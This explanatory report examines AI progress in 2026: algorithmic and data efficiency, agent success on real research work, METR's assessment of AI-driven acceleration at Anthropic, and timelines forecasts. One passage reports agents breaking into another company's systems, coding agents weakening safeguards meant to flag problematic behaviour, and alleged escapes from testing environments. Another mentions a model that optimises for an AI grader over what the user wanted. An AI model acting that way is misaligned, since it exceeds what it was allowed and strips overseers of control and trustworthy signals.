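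Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement, whereas multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the transformer, gives 21.7-fold.

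They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute. To reach a modest level of accuracy, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extending the two curves to the training budgets of 2023 gave this breakdown:

| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
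|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× |
| All the other changes counted | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

Gains multiply, so the researchers compared their logarithms. By that measure, the top two rows account for 88% of the total. They conclude that progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with long periods of refinement between rare design changes.

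The total is smaller than 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and that gap could include many small improvements that the study missed. A comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that it tested only six innovations when the field had produced more than 40. But even if small improvements made up the whole gap, the two large changes would still account for 72% of the total on a logarithmic scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that the omissions add a combined factor of less than 9, made up of 3 for networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, less than 1.5 for five other changes combined, and 2 for untested tricks.

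The more serious weakness is extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the largest LSTM experiments used about 100,000 times less compute than the 2023 models to which the curves extend. A small error in the slope would change the figure of 352 considerably, although the two changes still accounted for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. The earlier study had looked for changes of slope in published results and judged their effect negligible.

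This differs from the speedrun, where modest changes produced most of the gains, because of scale. A contest with a fixed, small model will mostly find improvements that work at that size, whereas an advance like the transformer shows its full value only as developers spend more. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by one of the researchers behind the Gundlach study, finds no speedrun record whose benefit clearly grows with model size. It puts progress for small models at about 1.6-fold a year with the data held fixed.

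### Better data

Neither the speedrun nor Gundlach's experiments measured the effect of better training text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of seven training recipes and seven collections of text, published between 2019 and 2025. Replacing the oldest text with the newest made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for replacing the oldest recipe with the newest.

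Most of that work was curation. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers used far larger scrapes of the web and trained software to predict which pages would help a model learn. Curation fits the incremental view well because developers can test one filter after another and keep those that help.

Better text may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poor text as well as good. The study also used fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Its gains overlapped, as Gundlach's did. Multiplying the 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains gives 44-fold, but the combined improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

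### How much comes from more compute?

In the original estimate for 2012 to 2023, compute contributed more than better methods. Developers increased training compute about ten-million-fold, while better methods added the equivalent of another 22,000-fold increase. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for about 62% of the combined growth.

If a few methods work better at larger scale, that division stops making sense. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares two simple formulas, in which C is capability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute:

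C = A × T

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 10, and researchers improve A to 100. Capability rises from 100 to 1,000 under the first formula, but stays at 100 under the second because there is too little compute to use the better algorithms. If T then rises to 100, capability reaches 10,000. A study that credits compute with a tenfold gain and algorithms with the rest would be misleading, because neither could have produced the result alone.

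Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a developer who keeps one transformer design and trains it with ever more compute. The developer's algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a slightly older transformer. What looks like steady algorithmic progress can therefore come from using more compute on one old breakthrough.

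Cause and effect may also run the other way. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale because companies were already buying more chips. If spending had grown more slowly, researchers might have found better methods for small models.

Estimates for recent years are even less certain. Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's newsletter article and worked on the 22,000-fold estimate, guesses that better methods and data now reduce the training compute needed for a given ability about tenfold a year. His 80% range is twofold to fiftyfold. He also notes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than algorithms that need scale.

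Claude Mythos Preview may be an example of a large jump in a single release. Todd reports that the model made about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, although outside estimates put it roughly on trend on Epoch AI's index. Todd thinks chance or an unusually large increase in training compute explains the jump better than AI-assisted research does. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests that it was about five times as large. An increase of that size can lift one release above the trend, but Anthropic would have to make the next model five times larger again to repeat the jump.

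## How well do agents do real work outside tests?

Real jobs are often messier than benchmark tasks, so a model's scores can overstate how useful it is. The most detailed public figures on real work come from OpenAI, which estimates how often agents succeed at tasks its own research staff give them. OpenAI published its latest estimates in *Research acceleration* on 18 November 2026.

### OpenAI's success rates

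OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report with the same main title, describes how the company judged success. An AI agent classified the outcome of each task. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have needed, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI updated the method for the November figures, which count only tasks that agents finished without human help.

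Leaving out uncertain cases could skew the reported success rate. If 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents are useful on more tasks than these rates suggest, because a researcher can intervene to correct an agent. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

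OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure ability alone. For example, if agents keep succeeding at 70% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, an increase in the share of easy tasks from 10% to 50% raises the overall success rate from 25% to 45%. The September data suggest that such a shift may have happened, since agent use grew notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs, which agents do well. But researchers were also delegating more high-level work, which would have lowered the success rate.

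Success also depends heavily on the type of work. The table combines success rates from OpenAI with others reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and in the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The breakdown covers 1 August to 18 October, and some categories are broader than others.

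| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users (inference and serving) | 25% |

The researchers use agents heavily despite these failures. The median researcher's daily use in October was worth $2,400 at OpenAI's list prices, up 62% from September. That would pay a human engineer for 20 hours at $120 an hour. At the 90th percentile, daily use reached $23,000, up 105%. EconoTimes notes that the increase can reflect a switch to more expensive models as well as more activity.

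OpenAI also surveyed 101 staff about what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. In another poll, described in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers preferred having the newest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. These answers show that the staff value the agents highly, but the choices were hypothetical.

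### Naam's 16-minute horizon

In his November 2026 essay *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that benchmarks badly mislead people about real work. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, which published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon. Extrapolating METR's benchmark results to newer models gives much longer task lengths for the same success rate, roughly nine hours (33 times OpenAI's figure) and six hours (41 times Google's).

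Part of this gap comes from comparing agents with different people. METR times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. If those researchers were ten times faster than newcomers, the upper estimate Naam gives, the remaining gaps would be about 3-fold and 4-fold, or seven to nine months of progress at METR's doubling time of 129 days. A smaller speed difference would leave larger gaps. As Naam acknowledges, METR and AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, both expected a difference of this sort.

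Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, and the agent's tools can break. Even a small share of bad requests can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 90 minutes on sound tasks, and its success rate follows the type of curve METR uses. If 15% of the requests it receives are impossible, it must succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks of about 11 minutes or less, so its measured 80% horizon falls from 90 minutes to about 11, even though its ability hasn't changed.

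Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for bad requests and tool errors, and says the uncertainty in that adjustment doesn't change his overall conclusions. The adjustment makes the comparison with benchmarks fairer, but employers care about the unadjusted figure too. Unclear requests are part of most jobs, and a good employee would ask for clarification.

Errors in the estimated task lengths can also make the 80% horizon too short. If the classifier labels some six-hour tasks as 20-minute ones, their failures lower the success rate for short tasks. METR's human times are uncertain too, but METR measured most of them.

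The result depends greatly on choosing 80% rather than 50%. Fitting METR's type of curve to just the two rates in OpenAI's table, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint, gives these horizons:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling every five months, which is slightly slower than METR's benchmark trend. The 80% horizon hardly grew. This partly supports Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts implied.

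The 80% figure is less certain, though, because it is much shorter than the tasks in the two bands used to calculate it. If the October success rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and if it were 37%, the horizon would be 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in both cases. Naam had success rates for more task lengths, but errors in judging outcomes and lengths would affect those rates too.

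The choice of tasks could bias the horizons in either direction. Researchers may keep the hardest work for themselves, which would make agents look more capable than they are. But trying an agent takes little time, so researchers may also give it many tasks they expect it to fail.

Real work is clearly harder for agents than METR's benchmark. Even the 50% horizon of about two hours on real work is less than a seventh of the 16 hours or more that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, although the models and the people used for comparison differ. The case for a 33-fold gap in ability is weaker because much of that gap can come from who times the tasks and how clear the requests are.

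### Tasks that need judgement

METR's older tasks are tidy and automatically scored, and they differ from most work in other ways that METR itself listed, as quoted in Transformer. None involves interacting with other agents, and few carry a penalty for a single mistake or require careful use of a limited resource. Lee points out that in an ordinary workplace, the goal may also change partway through, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well.

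In November 2026, METR tested models on tasks relevant to AI research that depend more on judgement. Newsroom America describes two of them:

- **Designing evaluations.** The models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers did not consider a single one useful.
- **Scoring philosophical arguments.** The models had to judge the quality of arguments, and they did worse than people.

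The first task is close to METR's own work, so its staff were well placed to judge the designs, though another organisation might have found a use for some of them. Answers to the second task can't be checked as reliably as code can with a software test. A model that does worse than people on it may have poor judgement, or may just apply different standards from the people whose scores METR used. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the move towards creative tasks and was not surprised by the results, but said much more work was needed.

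Kirgis and colleagues found a similar split between engineering and judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents could not have seen the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome on one of the questions.

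Using unpublished work makes it unlikely that the agents had memorised the answers, and the original authors knew the questions well. But two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at open-ended research, and authors may prefer their own approach. The models are also several months old, and newer ones might do better. In November, though, OpenAI's staff still told the company that agents had weak research judgement, planned experiments poorly and produced "AI slop", careless output that people had to check closely.

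GPT-6.2 Astra, however, has since set a record on TasteVal, a benchmark meant to measure "research taste", a feel for which experiments are worth running. But thezvi thinks the benchmark may mainly test experimental design, and warns that some of its material may have leaked to the model. He also collected complaints from users that Astra solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what they want. At Every, a 30-person company, no one who tried the model for their usual work switched back to it, and the staff found that it stopped too soon when building software from start to finish. Some users working on mathematics were delighted. Reviews like these are anecdotes from people who chose to comment.

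### Do agents make people more productive?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports a 2025 experiment by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for about five years on average, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. They had expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%.

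Random assignment means that the tasks done with AI were not simply harder. But these developers knew their projects extremely well, so they had less to gain from help, and most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the agents of 2026. The finding that still matters most is the gap between what the developers felt and what METR measured, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much an agent helps them.

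METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. It discussed the new evidence in early 2026, including in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result establishes a speedup.

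By then the design no longer worked well. Some developers refused to take part because they might have to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helped most on the missing tasks, so METR thought the true speedup was likely larger than its estimates, and it decided to change the design.

Faster coding doesn't necessarily lead to an equal increase in finished software. In a study that the MIT Sloan School of Management publicised in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

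One explanation is that writing code is only part of the work. Suppose it takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast but doesn't speed up anything else. A release then needs 0.64 + 0.36 / 2.8 = 0.77 of the original time, so a team can make 30% more releases. This calculation matches the study but is only an illustration, because a 180% rise in activity need not mean that developers work 2.8 times as fast. Some of the extra code may add little value.

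Checking the results also takes time, so an agent's success rate alone doesn't determine whether it saves time on a given kind of work. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, an agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the researcher does the job by hand when it fails. If writing the instructions takes ten minutes and checking the result takes 30, delegating saves 43 minutes on average. If checking takes 90 minutes, delegating adds 17 minutes on average, and the agent would need a success rate of at least 56% to save time.

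Checking can be a heavy burden even for mathematical proofs. On 6 October, OpenAI released a collection of results from an internal model, some with formal versions of their proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day after a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. It revised another 14 manuscripts that day and made further corrections later in the month.

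Some agents in 2026 also did things nobody had authorised, which limits what people can safely delegate. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that agents had escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents. Limiting agents' access more strictly reduces this risk but also rules out some of the work they could do.

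### Why checkable work is ahead

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl noted in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* in October 2025 that reasoning models had advanced mainly where answers were easy to verify. Reinforcement learning explains much of this, because it depends on scoring many attempts quickly. A research direction, by contrast, may take months to evaluate, and even then the result might have other causes, such as a lack of computing power. Developers can ask a person or another model to judge the direction earlier, but then the model being trained learns to satisfy the judge. This may be part of the problem with GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi describes as very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, even when the user wanted something else.

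Checks also help an agent while it works, as the failing test did in the clinic repair. But no error message appears when an agent chooses an unimportant research question, so it may carry out the project competently and return a result that nobody needs. Researchers at OpenAI still choose most research questions themselves, and in September high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote for them.

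In OpenAI's breakdown by kind of work, however, agents did better at communication, which is hard to score, than at writing code to run models, which programs can test. The results therefore don't fit a simple division between code and judgement. One possible reason is that the tests cover only part of what such code has to do. It may also have to run fast, avoid rare failures and work with systems that other teams are changing. A short message to colleagues can go wrong in fewer ways, and its author can usually tell quickly whether it is good enough.

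## Are agents speeding up AI research itself?

Much of the work that researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic give to agents goes into building the next model. If agents save time, that model arrives sooner, and if it is a better agent, it saves more time on the model after it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the end point of this loop, where an AI system designs and builds its successor without human help. No company claims to have reached that point, so the question for now is how much faster research goes when agents do part of it.

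### The part that stays slow

Someone has to think of a new training method, write the code, run the experiment on many chips and judge whether the result is real. Agents have sped up the coding most. People still choose most of the ideas, and a training run takes just as long when an agent starts it.

As with software releases, faster coding shortens only part of the job. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and agents make 60 days of the work ten times faster. The project then takes 6 + 40 = 46 days, which is about 2.2 times faster. Even if the agents did their part instantly, the project would still take 40 days, a 2.5-fold speedup. To make the whole project five times faster, agents would have to speed up 89% of the work tenfold.

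In general, if agents make a share a of the work s times faster, the speedup of the whole is:

1 / (1 − a + a/s)

Once s is large, better agents add little unless they also take over new kinds of work.

### Can more labour make up for scarce chips?

The example assumes that nothing can shorten the remaining 40 days. But if those days are spent waiting for chips, a company with plenty of cheap labour could shorten them by planning its experiments more carefully, testing ideas on smaller models or writing code that uses the chips more efficiently.

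*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this problem as a question about two inputs, cognitive labour and research compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for the pace of research is:

pace = (0.6 Lᵖ + 0.4 Kᵖ)^(1/p), with σ = 1 / (1 − p)

L is labour and K is compute, both set to 1 at the start. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the example above. If compute stays at 1 while agents multiply the labour, the pace becomes:

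| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 100 times as much | 2.5 | 15.8 | 41.0 |
| Unlimited | 2.5 | No limit | No limit |

When σ is below 1, compute and labour are "gross complements", and a shortage of compute eventually stops the gains, however much labour the agents supply. When σ is 1 or more, adding labour can keep raising the pace, though ten times the labour still brings much less than a tenfold speedup.

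Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a shortage of computing power for experiments, rather than of researchers, holds AI companies back. It quotes a member of Google's Gemini team who guessed that ten times more compute would make the programme perhaps five times faster. If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour (σ) is 1, and doubling both doubles the pace of research, that guess implies that ten times more labour would only double the pace. One person's guess can't establish a general rule, but it shows how a large increase in labour could have a modest effect.

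### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR conducted the most detailed outside study of whether agents are speeding up AI research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the analysis. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

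METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute measures, headcount, and records of how staff used AI. Anthropic turned down a few requests. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

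The data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October. The estimate was lower without the newest models. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's newer data. People who follow only public releases therefore see the change late.

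Brinsa explains that the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of method. When METR changed its assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR also considered other evidence, and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3, and some of its team disagreed with the main conclusion.

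Readers can't check much of that other evidence. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, but he accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

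### A faster pace, a single jump or a slow start

Toby Ord reads the benchmark scores differently. After allowing for a one-off gain from the larger training run behind Claude Mythos Preview, he finds progress was only about 1.4 times as fast, Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast.

For example, suppose the index used to rise by 15 points a year and then rose by 28.5, which is 1.9 times as fast. If the larger training run accounts for 7.5 of those points, the remaining 21 are 1.4 times the old rate.

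The old rate may also be a poor baseline. Anthropic's progress was fairly slow before late 2025, and a company that is behind can improve quickly for a while by catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. If Anthropic's normal rate in the example was 20 points a year instead of 15, then 28.5 points is about 1.4 times as fast. With both corrections, the new rate is 21 points a year against a normal rate of 20, so the acceleration almost disappears.

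METR also suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do. If so, a comparison with those rivals could understate Anthropic's progress.

OpenAI's public models show less sign of a doubling. They gained about 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, compared with Epoch AI's trend of 14 points a year for the best models from any company. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so this small difference is evidence against agents having doubled the pace everywhere. But it doesn't rule out a recent acceleration in OpenAI's unreleased models.

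The objections about Anthropic have good replies. Its newer internal models continued the faster trend after Mythos Preview, which makes a single jump less likely. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, points out that the benchmark scores were only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, and not the main reason for its conclusion. METR says that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. The published scores alone support some acceleration at Anthropic but leave its size very uncertain.

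### What caused the speedup?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic used more compute, but it had also been increasing its compute before October 2025. If compute grows fourfold every year, that can explain steady progress but not why the rate has doubled.

Other inputs may have contributed, since a company can speed up by hiring more researchers and giving them more chips for experiments, even if its agents don't improve. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It calls that share very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

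If the 80% share is right and applies to the increase over the old rate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. In that case, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution, instead of 1.9 times.

Rodriguez cites the timing as support for AI's role, because the faster trend began around when Claude became able to code on its own for hours. METR thinks other causes played a large part in the same period, which weakens this evidence. In the interviews, researchers described AI's effect more directly. One said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another said promising discoveries came about because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

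In that account, people supply many of the ideas and agents make those ideas easy to test. Running more tests helps most when nobody knows in advance which ideas will work, and helps less if the tests all have to wait for the same chips.

### How much of the research do agents lead?

Anthropic publishes an automation index, its estimate of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". The estimate rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the models' errors could affect the estimate.

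The share of research that Claude leads, 26%, also differs from how much it speeds research up. If the share refers to working time, doing all of that work instantly would make research 1.35 times as fast, with everything else unchanged. Most of a doubling in speed would therefore have to come from the other 74%, where people lead and agents help. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working alone.

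According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of model training, but saw early signs of more independent work in several parts of the process.

Output is easier to count but is a weaker measure of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026. It warns that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. An agent can also add hundreds of lines for a task that a good programmer would have done by changing ten.

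### Why people overestimate their own speedup

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff said that the company's best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times as productive at their own work. That was about double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very weak evidence.

A twelvefold gain on some tasks can mean only a twofold gain for the company. By the formula for partial automation, making 55% of the work 12 times faster doubles the overall pace if the rest doesn't change. Making that work six times faster would raise the overall pace to 1.8 times the original. The reported gain could therefore double from sixfold to twelvefold while the company sped up by only about a tenth.

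People may also overestimate the speedup by counting time saved on work they wouldn't otherwise have done. Suppose a researcher uses an agent to make 20 charts in an hour, which would have taken two days by hand. She may count that as a large speedup, but without the agent she might have made only the two charts that mattered. METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey that asked one question about how much faster people worked and three about how much more valuable their output was. METR considered such surveys a useful addition to other evidence, but warned that people find complicated numerical questions hard to answer accurately.

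The developers in METR's 2025 trial mistook a slowdown for a speedup. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers.

Making a whole company much more productive takes more than writing code faster. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would be just as well off if it lost all AI assistance but its technical staff did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The essay considers a gain of that size very unlikely.

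### Can the loop sustain itself?

Even if AI has helped speed up research, the acceleration may not last, because each improvement in AI makes research faster but the next one may be harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses simple models to study how AI may speed up research. METR researchers helped write the paper to find out whether to expect an acceleration (METR, 2026).

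Suppose each doubling of capability takes twice as much research work as the one before. The outcome then depends on how much each doubling speeds up research:

| Effect of each doubling on research speed | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as fast | 12 months | 8 months | 5.3 months | 3.6 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 12 months | 16 months | 21.3 months | 28.4 months |

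AI speeds up research in both rows, but progress keeps accelerating by itself only in the first. METR's estimate of a twofold pace compares one recent period with one earlier period, so it doesn't show which row is closer to reality. Anthropic was also still adding staff and chips, so nobody has seen whether the loop would continue without more of either.

The acceleration does not yet seem self-sustaining, because it still depends on people. They lead most of Anthropic's research and supervise the rest. OpenAI's staff still find that agents have weak research judgement, which matters more as coding takes up less of each project. The evidence of acceleration is also strongest for tasks that can be specified and graded. A company could get much better at those without its research ideas improving as quickly.

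Scarce compute could also stop the gains soon. If σ is 0.5 and the other assumptions in the compute example hold, the pace cannot exceed 2.5 times the old rate, so a company at twice the old rate is already near the limit. If σ is 2, the same company has barely begun to benefit. Further measurements would help distinguish these cases if they accounted for the growth in compute.

The case that agents' speedup of AI research may soon sustain itself rests on how quickly they are taking over new work and on the lack of an obvious obstacle. METR found no sign that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or experiment compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. According to the blogger Zvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis.

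Some of the measurements may also understate the change. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks are not rising much faster than before, even though models have begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and said after METR's report that he had been seriously wrong.

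Anthropic's safety policy calls for further precautions when the company observes or expects what it calls dramatic acceleration, meaning that AI doubles the earlier pace of progress. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that the speedup was less than twofold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one indicator in the private version of the report and concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models as of mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

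Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing of 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold, and in the version of 10 November it treated the threshold as already reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Anthropic based this decision on both the current pace and what it expected from its next models, so it was not claiming that Claude could already improve itself without people.

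## How fast is progress expected to continue, and what could slow it?

If the best agents of December 2026 have a 50% time horizon of 40 hours, the top of Benjamin Todd's estimate, they would need 2.1 more doublings to reach a working month (167 hours) and 5.6 to reach a working year (2,000 hours). The table shows when they would reach each length if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the rate reported for METR's November update, or every seven months, METR's original estimate.

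| Horizon | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7 months (July 2027) | 14 months (February 2028) |
| One working year | 20 months (August 2028) | 40 months (spring 2030) |

The choice of doubling time moves the dates in the lower row by about 20 months, more than a plausible error in the starting point would. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human task times. A plausible systematic error moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That would shift every date by 1.2 doublings, or about four months on the faster trend and eight on the slower one. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. He could not test whether METR had timed more skilled people on its harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

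Both columns are based on the assumptions that the doubling time stays constant and that difficulty keeps rising with task length as it has so far. Cotra doubts the second assumption for tasks that take weeks, because a team can divide a month-long project into parts, whereas someone debugging a single failing test has to hold the whole problem in mind. If every long project could be divided cleanly, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and the time horizon would rise sharply. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project precisely enough might itself take two months.

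Extrapolating from real work gives later dates. On the research tasks OpenAI's staff gave to agents, the 50% horizon was a little over two hours in October and had been doubling about every five months. At that rate, it would reach a working month in May 2029.

### What the forecasters are forecasting

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, now gives some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Their individual estimates of the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 range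 from 35% to 65%.

The group's estimated date depends on the method. Extending the recent trend in models' research taste gives July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated give late 2027, and its staff's reports of their own speedup give mid-2028. The group also simulated AI progress and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, a figure based on its interpretation of METR's report on Anthropic. The median date in those runs was February 2027.

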